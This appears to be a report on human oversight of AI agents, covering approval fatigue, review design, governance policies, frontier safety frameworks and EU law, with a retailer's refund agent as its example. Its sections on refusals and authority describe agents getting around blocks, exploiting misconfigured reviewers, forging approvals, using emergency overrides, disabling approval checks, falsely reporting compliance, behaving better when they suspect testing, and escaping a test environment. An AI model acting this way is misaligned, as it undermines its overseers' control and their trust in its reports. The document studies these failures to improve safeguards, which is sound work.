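People who have to approve one request after another tend to stop reading them, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect it to much older findings about automation, such as people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983. The more a machine handles, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the operator has to step in.

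Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents wears down a person's ability to oversee them. Their position paper draws on research from many fields, much of which did not involve agents. Anthropic's experiment fits their argument, at least within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important moments and to build interfaces that help a person regain an overall picture of what the agent is doing. At the retailer, the approval screen could require the clerk to select the evidence that supports a refund before the "approve" button becomes active.

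Usage data are weaker evidence of approval fatigue than the experiment, although they are often cited as proof of it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in a hundred deserved refusal.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But developers may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is little evidence of whether they would catch something dangerous.

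The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

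That may be sensible for code, where most mistakes are easy to undo. But the reasons people gave for interrupting were mostly not about danger. The most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone who interrupts to correct a misunderstanding may not react fast enough to stop a deletion that takes a second.

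### Whether the system abides by a refusal

Blocking an action does little good if the agent finds another way to do the same thing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether agents try to get around a block. Each run began just after an automated reviewer had blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. It usually retried much the same command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did not try to get around the block in any run.

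Both models complied less often with ordinary barriers, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the attempts. The difference between the two tests suggests that an agent is more likely to obey a refusal that comes with an explanation than a bare error message. The retailer's payment service could therefore return "a clerk has refused this claim, do not retry" instead of a numbered error code.

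OpenAI also tested how an agent behaves under a confirmation policy that tells it to get the user's approval before certain steps, such as making a purchase. The tests used simulated workplace software and were deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
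|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent outside | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra had less room to improve, and its rate of sending data outside did not fall. Telling an agent when to ask takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but even the better model made an unauthorised transaction in about one test in 23. These were hard cases, so the rate for ordinary claims should be lower. Still, a retailer that wants every refund above $100 to be approved first should have the payment service hold the money until then.

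The service also has to check the approval itself. In the workplace tests by Lee and colleagues, one agent recorded an approval that nobody had given and then submitted the document. Another tried to sign with a colleague's name and, when the software rejected this, used an emergency option. Emergency options were the most common route, used in 52 of the 178 violations that Lee and colleagues examined closely. The clerk's approval should therefore be stored in a system the agent cannot write to, and the agent's credential should not include any emergency override.

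### How often agents exceed their authority

Agents can also overstep when nobody has refused them anything. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had asked, such as archiving emails when asked only to suggest which ones to archive. From these they built 286 test tasks, each of which could be completed safely. They put no technical barriers in place to prevent overstepping, because they wanted to measure the agent's own restraint. A simulated user could answer the agent's questions.

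Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in another. More reasoning made no overall difference, but the harness (the software around the model) did. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in a third, so a deployer cannot rely on a rate measured for the same model in a different harness.

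Zhang and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 19.1% of runs that completed the task, almost the same as the overall rate, so success did not indicate whether an agent had kept to its restrictions. In matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorised actions more often under everyday pressure (23.5%) than when they met malicious instructions (17.6%). A refund agent that resists every prompt injection may still exceed its authority to help an honest customer who is in a hurry.

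Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The link held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning setting and type of task, but it does not prove that asking was the cause, because a generally cautious model may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also rejected every unauthorised proposal, unlike Anthropic's testers.

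In real use the rates appear to be much lower. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, with simulated tool responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one flagged case, Astra set up a recurring helper agent and turned off the requirement that each action be approved. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes similar behaviour in internal use. The model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised, and very occasionally started sub-agents with the checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always to finish the user's task.

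A completion is a single model output, and an agent can produce dozens in one task. At a rate of 0.01%, a company with a million completions a day could see up to 100 such cases daily. Both figures exclude cases the monitors missed, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning gives monitors less information than its predecessor's did.

These rates range from under 0.1% to almost 20%, and are higher still in Lee and colleagues' tests, mainly because the tasks differ. OpenAI replayed everyday work, Zhang and colleagues modelled their tasks on known failures, and Lee and colleagues made every task impossible to complete without breaking a rule. The refund agent will mostly handle everyday work, but if a customer demands $400 at 3 a.m., when no clerk is on duty, it faces a task much like Lee and colleagues' tasks. The retailer can address this by defining "claim held, reply due by noon" as a successful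 outcome, so that the agent can finish its job without paying.

Explicit limits also help. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in OpenAI's system card, put Astra in simulated security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often asked for permission first (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) when only automated messages came back. Software that handles an agent's approval requests therefore needs to treat silence or an automatic reply as a refusal.

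Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that also tested Astra, found that in its reasoning, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Astra made such remarks less often in OpenAI's replayed tasks, at 9.6%, and when OpenAI excluded the tasks with these remarks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's improvement over its predecessor is therefore probably real, but its zero counts do not guarantee that it will always obey.

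### Choosing when a person should review

A deployer can have a person approve each action or a plan, have software review the actions, or check them afterwards. The choice depends mainly on whether the action can be reversed and how often it occurs.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Resource limits and review afterwards (a $12 refund) | Automated review and fixed rules on every action (a message that could contain an address) |
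| Rare | Approval of a plan (a disputed claim with several steps) | Automated review, then a person's approval (deleting a customer's account) |

Requiring approval for each action lets a person review it before it happens, but every extra prompt uses up attention. Suppose the retailer's clerks see 40 claims above $100 a day, of which four are fraudulent, and catch 17% of the frauds. Over ten days they stop about seven. The retailer then lowers the limit to $25, so the clerks see 400 claims a day with 20 frauds among them, including the same four large ones. If their catch rate drops to 5%, they will stop ten frauds in ten days, but only two of the large ones, down from seven. These catch rates come from testers reading computer commands, so clerks' rates would differ, but any similar drop would have the same effect.

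Approving a plan lets a user make one careful decision instead of dozens of hurried ones. Anthropic added this option to Claude Code because users sometimes stopped paying attention to repeated prompts. However, the agent may not follow the plan, or may run into something the plan did not cover. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work, and found that some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Software can make that assumption safer by limiting what each approval permits. If a clerk approves a $400 refund for one order, the payment service should accept only that amount, for that order, to the card that paid for it.

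An agent can also decide when to ask for approval. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks. Letting the agent decide spares people many unnecessary prompts, but it relies on the judgement of the system being supervised. If the agent wrongly concludes that a customer is entitled to a refund, it will have no reason to ask.

Automated review does not tire and can cover every action. Cursor, which sells a rival coding tool, reports that its reviewing classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that only about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted. That is few enough for people to read each prompt. Automated review still has consistent blind spots. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples, its classifier missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review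 high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice makes sense if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system well, even though people in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Reviewing afterwards suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as edits to code under version control. It causes no delay, and the reviewer can work from a sample. However, the reviewer should not rely on the agent's account. Lee and colleagues had a language model classify the final reports from 178 runs in which an agent had broken a rule. The agent falsely reported that it had complied in 60 runs, and disclosed the violation, with or without an excuse, in only 67. In most of the others, it described the action without calling it a violation. The retailer's reviewer should therefore compare the payment service's log with the courier's records before reading the agent's summary, if they read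 it at all.

Test results can mislead reviewers too. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom found agents' code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A reviewer of refunds could make the same mistake by checking only that each payment was under $100.

People tend to loosen restrictions as they gain confidence, and individual Claude Code users often do so through habit. An organisation can loosen them deliberately and in stages, as a pilot in Utah does with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. If the refund agent proposed 300 refunds between $100 and $200 without a mistake, the retailer could be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on such claims was below about 1%. But that record would be no evidence of the agent's accuracy if the clerks had approved all 300 without reading them, so someone else should recheck those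 claims before the retailer raises the limit.

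## Governance policies inside the organisation

An engineer at the retailer could raise the refund agent's limit from $100 to $200 in a minute. The retailer's governance policy determines whether the engineer may do so and who has to agree first. Such a policy also sets out who may put the system into use, who owns each risk, who can stop the system, who can grant exceptions and who must be told when something goes wrong.

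The owner of a risk is accountable for it and has enough authority and money to reduce it. The head of customer service might own fraud losses, and the privacy officer might own leaked addresses. If nobody owns unfair refusals, the retailer probably won't compare refusal rates each month, because the comparison takes staff time and its results may cost the retailer money.

### Policies, procedures and technical rules

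A policy sets out what must be true and who is responsible for it. A procedure lists the steps people take to follow the policy, and a technical rule is a condition that software enforces. The retailer's policy might require a person to judge every large or unusual refund. Under the procedure, a clerk opens the claim, checks the courier's record, notes the evidence and approves or refuses the refund. The technical rule makes the payment service reject any refund above $100 that lacks approval from a clerk's account.

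The technical rule applies at all hours and doesn't depend on anyone remembering it, but it covers less than the policy. Engineers could not define "unusual", so they left it out, and a fraudster can avoid the rule by spreading $95 claims over ten accounts. The software requires only a click from the clerk, whether or not the clerk has assessed the claim. The code also doesn't record the reason for the limit, so an engineer who finds the number 100 two years later cannot tell whether it came from a study of past fraud or from a guess.

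Exceptions lose the most meaning when a policy is turned into code. A rule that "a manager may override the limit in an emergency" easily becomes an override button that works for anyone who can reach it, including the agent, as in Lee and colleagues' workplace tests. The retailer can reduce these losses by recording the reason for each rule beside it in the code and by having the policy's owner check what the engineers built.

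### Seven instruments

An inventory lists every AI system in use, with its owner, model, tools and credentials. The organisation cannot apply its other governance instruments to a system that nobody has listed. An inventory also helps to find shared causes of failure, for example by showing that the refund agent and the fraud filter run on the same rented model.

Approval before deployment means a named person accepts the remaining risk in writing. The approval should list the conditions that would end it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has the company record foreseeable conditions that would undermine its justification for releasing a model. The retailer could approve its agent for one version of the model, for refunds up to $100, and as long as fraud losses stay below $2,000 a week.

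Change control rules specify which changes need a new approval. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls for a fresh assessment when a new version is materially more capable and the difference could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. A deployer often has less warning of changes, because the provider can replace the model. The retailer can ask for a fixed version and rerun its 500 staged fraud claims before accepting a new one.

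Separation of duties prevents one person from both making a change and approving it. Accountants have long used it against embezzlement. AI systems can undermine it without anybody noticing, because an engineer may have one copy of a model write a change and another copy review it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned. Such a review may find errors, but it cannot count as separation of duties, because a model with dangerous goals would have a reason to approve the assessment.

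An incident response plan names who investigates, who contains the damage and who informs the people affected. For the refund agent, the most useful part of the plan may be a phone number that someone answers at night. OpenAI's framework accepts reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and then requires a search for the root cause.

Internal audit compares practice with the policy. An auditor might select 50 refunds above $100 at random and check that a clerk approved each one before payment. If all 50 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such refunds lacked prior approval. The auditor would still need to recheck the evidence to find out whether the clerks' decisions were sound.

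A whistleblowing channel lets employees report a breach without going through the manager responsible for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report anonymously and choose among several recipients. If a report concerns the officer who runs the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also promises to protect staff who report from retaliation and to update the board on reports every quarter. Without such a channel, every other check could fail together, because the same manager may control the approvals, the audit and the reviewers' careers.

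### How two standards arrange them

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. Under it, an organisation sets a policy, assesses its risks, applies controls, audits the results and corrects what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. The AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups its recommendations under four functions. *Govern* covers roles and culture, *Map* covers the setting and possible harms, *Measure* covers testing, and *Manage* covers the response to risks.

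| Instrument | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Records of data, tools, computing and staff | Govern: an inventory of AI systems |
| Approval before deployment | Impact assessment, and requirements to meet before release | Manage: a decision on whether to proceed |
| Change control | Control of planned changes, and a new risk assessment for significant ones | Manage: change management after release |
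| Separation of duties | Defined roles and impartial auditors | Measure: assessors who did not build the system |
| Incident response | A plan for informing users, and correction of causes | Manage: communication and recovery |
| Internal audit | Audits at planned intervals, then review by top management | Govern: periodic review of risk management |
| Whistleblowing | A process for reporting concerns | Govern: a culture of communicating risk, but no specific channel |

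An outside body can certify an organisation under the ISO standard, while the NIST framework is voluntary and has no certificate. The ISO certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so the retailer could earn one even if its agent is poor at recognising fraud. Neither document contains a spending limit or an acceptable miss rate, so the organisation has to choose those itself. OpenAI names both as influences on its approach but does not explain what it took from either.

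### Who can stop the system

Under NIST's Manage function, organisations should also have a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves, and people responsible for using it. *Stop authority* is the right to do this without someone else's approval. It matters because people already need time to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the system, and waiting for approval would add to the delay.

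A shutdown can be quick once someone orders it. In November 2026 OpenAI published an account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. In 35 seconds, one copy of the refund agent could send 17 refunds, worth up to $1,700 in total. If a clerk first has to find a manager, the delay will probably cost far more.

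Suppose finding the manager takes 20 minutes, while a clerk with authority to stop the agent could act within two. If losses run at $3,000 a minute and are capped at $10,000 for each copy of the agent, giving the clerk that authority saves up to $4,000 per copy. A mistaken stop that lasts an hour would send about 41 of the day's 980 honest claims to the clerks, which costs about $82 at $2 a claim. On these figures, the clerk should stop the agent even if the chance of a real attack is about 2%. The calculation leaves out annoyed customers and assumes enough clerks are on duty.

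Restarting the agent is rarely as urgent as stopping it, so it deserves more caution. The retailer could let any clerk stop the agent but require two managers to restart it. It also has to define how to stop each kind of harm. Revoking the agent's payment credential halts refunds while letting it continue to answer questions, but if the agent is leaking addresses, the retailer needs to revoke its access to customer records instead. Clerks will hesitate to stop the agent if the last person who did so by mistake was reprimanded.

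### Capability thresholds at three AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models make similar decisions before any deployer is involved. Their safety frameworks, which laws in California and the European Union now require, are based on *capability thresholds*. A threshold is a capability dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model against the thresholds and has to show that its safeguards are adequate if the model reaches one.

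One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model's ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, the company promises to maintain classifiers that block dangerous requests, control who gets exemptions, and continually try to break its own defences. Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if the company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate in the policy's example turns a ninefold yearly improvement into an 81-fold one (9 × 9).

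OpenAI uses three tiers for each of several risks. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is cautious because a test that reveals a dangerous capability is easier to interpret than one that doesn't.

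For each critical level, Google recommends a security level for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. It recommends security level "2+", which includes defences against insiders, for AI that helps with weapons. It recommends level 3 for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, and level 4 for AI that could replace any of Google's own teams working on AI capabilities. Google may accept less if it judges the existing security adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models to the same degree.

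The frameworks differ more in who decides and in what follows if the safeguards are too weak.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Role of the board | Receives the decision, and must approve if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Can reverse the decision | Not specified |
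| If safeguards fall short | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on rivals, and discretion otherwise | No deployment until further measures reduce the risk enough | No external release or high-risk internal use until the risk is acceptable |
| Outside review | Required for heavily redacted reports on models past the research threshold | Optional | Where appropriate |

The OpenAI entries combine the company's May framework with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to which the May framework refers readers for details of who decides. Google restricts internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research and misalignment. For its thresholds on help with weapons or cyberattacks, it requires these safeguards only before external release.

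Google's wording is the hardest to hold anyone to. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The framework does not specify whose decision an employee should challenge if they think a release is unsafe. OpenAI's rule sounds the strictest, but the company also decides what counts as acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 document, objects that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

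### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If one careless rival is close behind, the policy requires no delay, although the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

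Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses the means to do safety research. But its rivals can reason the same way. Google counts weak safeguards on other companies' public models as a reason why its own release would add little risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The frameworks therefore share a cause of failure, because one company's lapse can lower the standard at the others. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This is a partial safeguard, since it involves more people in the decision but does not change the argument.

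### Whether the companies follow their policies

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tested the frameworks in practice by approaching or crossing important thresholds. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* early evidence that its coming model Astra might meet its critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company had also just had a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It paused some of its training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

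This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, even when the change has a real downside for the company. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the assessment and approved the release. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while its most capable model was approaching the top level.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A framework can stay unchanged while the staff who carry it out move elsewhere. An outsider would need to know whether the people who assess severe risks still have the time, access and standing to delay a release.

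For Anthropic, the hard question was whether it had crossed its research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's answer changed. The August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined an unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

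On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that results demonstrating faster progress arrive only after the research has happened, so a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could publish their overall conclusions freely, so readers have an independent opinion but few of the grounds for it.

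Anthropic then went further than its policy clearly required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), adds that outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun work at the company. Under the policy, the same executives who began such a pause decide when it ends, unless one of the two situations involving rivals applies.

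Anthropic also grades itself against published goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers. The goal was to match or beat all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The policy lists a similar ability among the company's plans for the research threshold, so at least this part was ready before the November announcement, by the company's own assessment.

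A company can also stay within its policy by changing it. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026, and two of them changed its definition of the research threshold. Under the July version, a constant or slowing overall rate of progress does not count, even if AI contributes a great deal to that progress. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. Revisions are reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes every version, so outsiders can compare its conduct with what it promised at the time. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions covers only whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe.

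Most deployers do not publish their policies, so outsiders cannot make even this comparison. The clearest figures are about individual habits, such as how often Claude Code users bypass its permission checks. Some employers may have allowed this. But if a retailer's policy requires those checks, the retailer should make them impossible to switch off rather than rely on developers to leave them on.

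### The refund agent's policy in six lines

The retailer's own policy can be much shorter than the AI companies' frameworks:

1. The head of customer service approves each new version of the agent, after the fraud manager and the privacy officer have signed the test results.
2. A clerk must judge every refund above $100 before the money leaves.
3. All copies together may refund at most $60,000 a day, and two managers must agree to raise any limit.
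4. Any clerk may stop the agent without asking, and two managers must agree to restart it.
5. The head of customer service may grant exceptions in writing, with a reason, for up to seven days.
6. Staff must report a leaked address or a suspected fraud to the duty manager within an hour, and may report a breach of this policy directly to the internal auditor.

| Line | What software can enforce | What needs a person |
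|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval | No release without three signatures | Reading the results and accepting the risk |
| 2. Large refunds | Holding the payment | Judging the claim |
| 3. Daily cap | The cap, and two approvals for a change | Choosing the amount |
| 4. Stopping | Cutting off access at once, and blocking a restart by one person | Noticing that something is wrong |
| 5. Exceptions | The expiry date | Deciding whether the reason is good enough |
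| 6. Reporting | Alerts about known patterns, and a form that bypasses managers | Recognising an incident and being willing to report it |

Software can enforce almost all of line 3 and very little of line 6. In the other lines, it can ensure that the right person makes a decision, but not that the person thinks about it. The retailer should therefore give the clerks and managers in the right-hand column enough time for the job and name a deputy for each manager. Otherwise, line 4 could leave the agent switched off for a week because one of the two managers is on holiday, and someone would soon ask an engineer to bypass the rule.

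## What the law and regulators require

The retailer's head of customer service can grant an exception to the company's refund policy, but not to a statute. Law adds outside enforcement to voluntary measures, because a court or regulator can act even when no one inside the organisation wants to.

Law also changes who pays for harm. Fraud costs the retailer money, so it has a reason to prevent fraud even without the law, but a wrongful refusal saves it money. Suppose the average refused claim is worth $40, and one wronged customer in 50 pursues the claim. If the retailer then pays only the $40 it owed, each wrongful refusal costs it 80 cents on average. Wrongful refusals would lose the retailer money only if each proven case cost it more than $2,000, which is one reason fines can be much larger than the harm in a single case.

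Minimum standards matter most when companies compete. An AI company that would delay a risky release only if its rivals did the same no longer has that excuse when the same law binds them all. Reporting duties make companies disclose information they might otherwise withhold. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the Hugging Face site. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

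### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Apart from bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses credit, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The duties most relevant to layered safeguards are in the European Commission's *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 13* on information for deployers, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 15* on robustness and *Article 26* on deployers' conduct.

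| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system | Organisational and technical |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that state accuracy, limits and known risks | Trust |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Autonomy restriction |
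| 15 | Provider | Make the system accurate and resistant to faults and attacks | Technical |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor and report | Organisational |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to treating safeguards as a set. Providers must design risks out where technically feasible, control the rest, and then inform and, where appropriate, train deployers. They must judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and overall. They must also give "due consideration" to how the Act's requirements interact, but this need not include measuring how often two safeguards fail together. Testing must use metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, but the Act sets no numbers. A provider that accepts a 10% miss rate and one that accepts 0.1% could both comply if they can defend their choices.

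Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, robustness may come from technical redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. The article does not require the backup to be independent, so on a literal reading a second copy of the same model could count. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the matching rule for general-purpose models.

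Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks and level of autonomy, and a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Providers also have to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for this problem between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can add a warning to the approval screen, but the deployer decides how many claims a clerk must process per hour. Awareness may also not help much with approval fatigue, since a warning does not shorten a long session.

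Deployers have the most concrete duties. Under Article 26, a deployer must ensure that the people who oversee a system have training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

The refund agent probably falls outside all five articles, because refunds are not among the listed high-risk uses. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent could count as a credit-scoring system and fall under the strict rules.

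A simpler duty does apply if the retailer serves customers in the EU. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the provider of a system that talks to people must ensure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. A company can also count as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The retailer built its agent around a model rented from an AI company and runs it in its own chat, so it may be the agent's legal provider and should not assume that the AI company will inform customers.

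Older laws cover some of the other harms. If the agent leaks an address, for example, EU data protection law generally requires the retailer to notify the authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Duties in force and duties postponed

None of the five articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation signed on 8 July postponed them. The regulation's text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

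| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, such as social scoring; support for staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
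| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The amendment also clarifies the literacy duty. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

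Lawmakers said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. 高 notes that only eight member states had told the Commission their main contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

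Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. She considers the high-risk rules too demanding and wanted lawmakers to change the duties themselves. Supporters of the rules could also dislike the delay, since it leaves job and credit applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

The new dates also give companies a reason to launch early. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A provider that launches in November 2027 can avoid duties that would apply to the same product in January 2028. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so how many remain exempt depends on which changes regulators treat as significant.

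### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the retailer rents, are already enforceable. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. One of its three chapters, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), covers the most capable models, which could cause harm on a very large scale.

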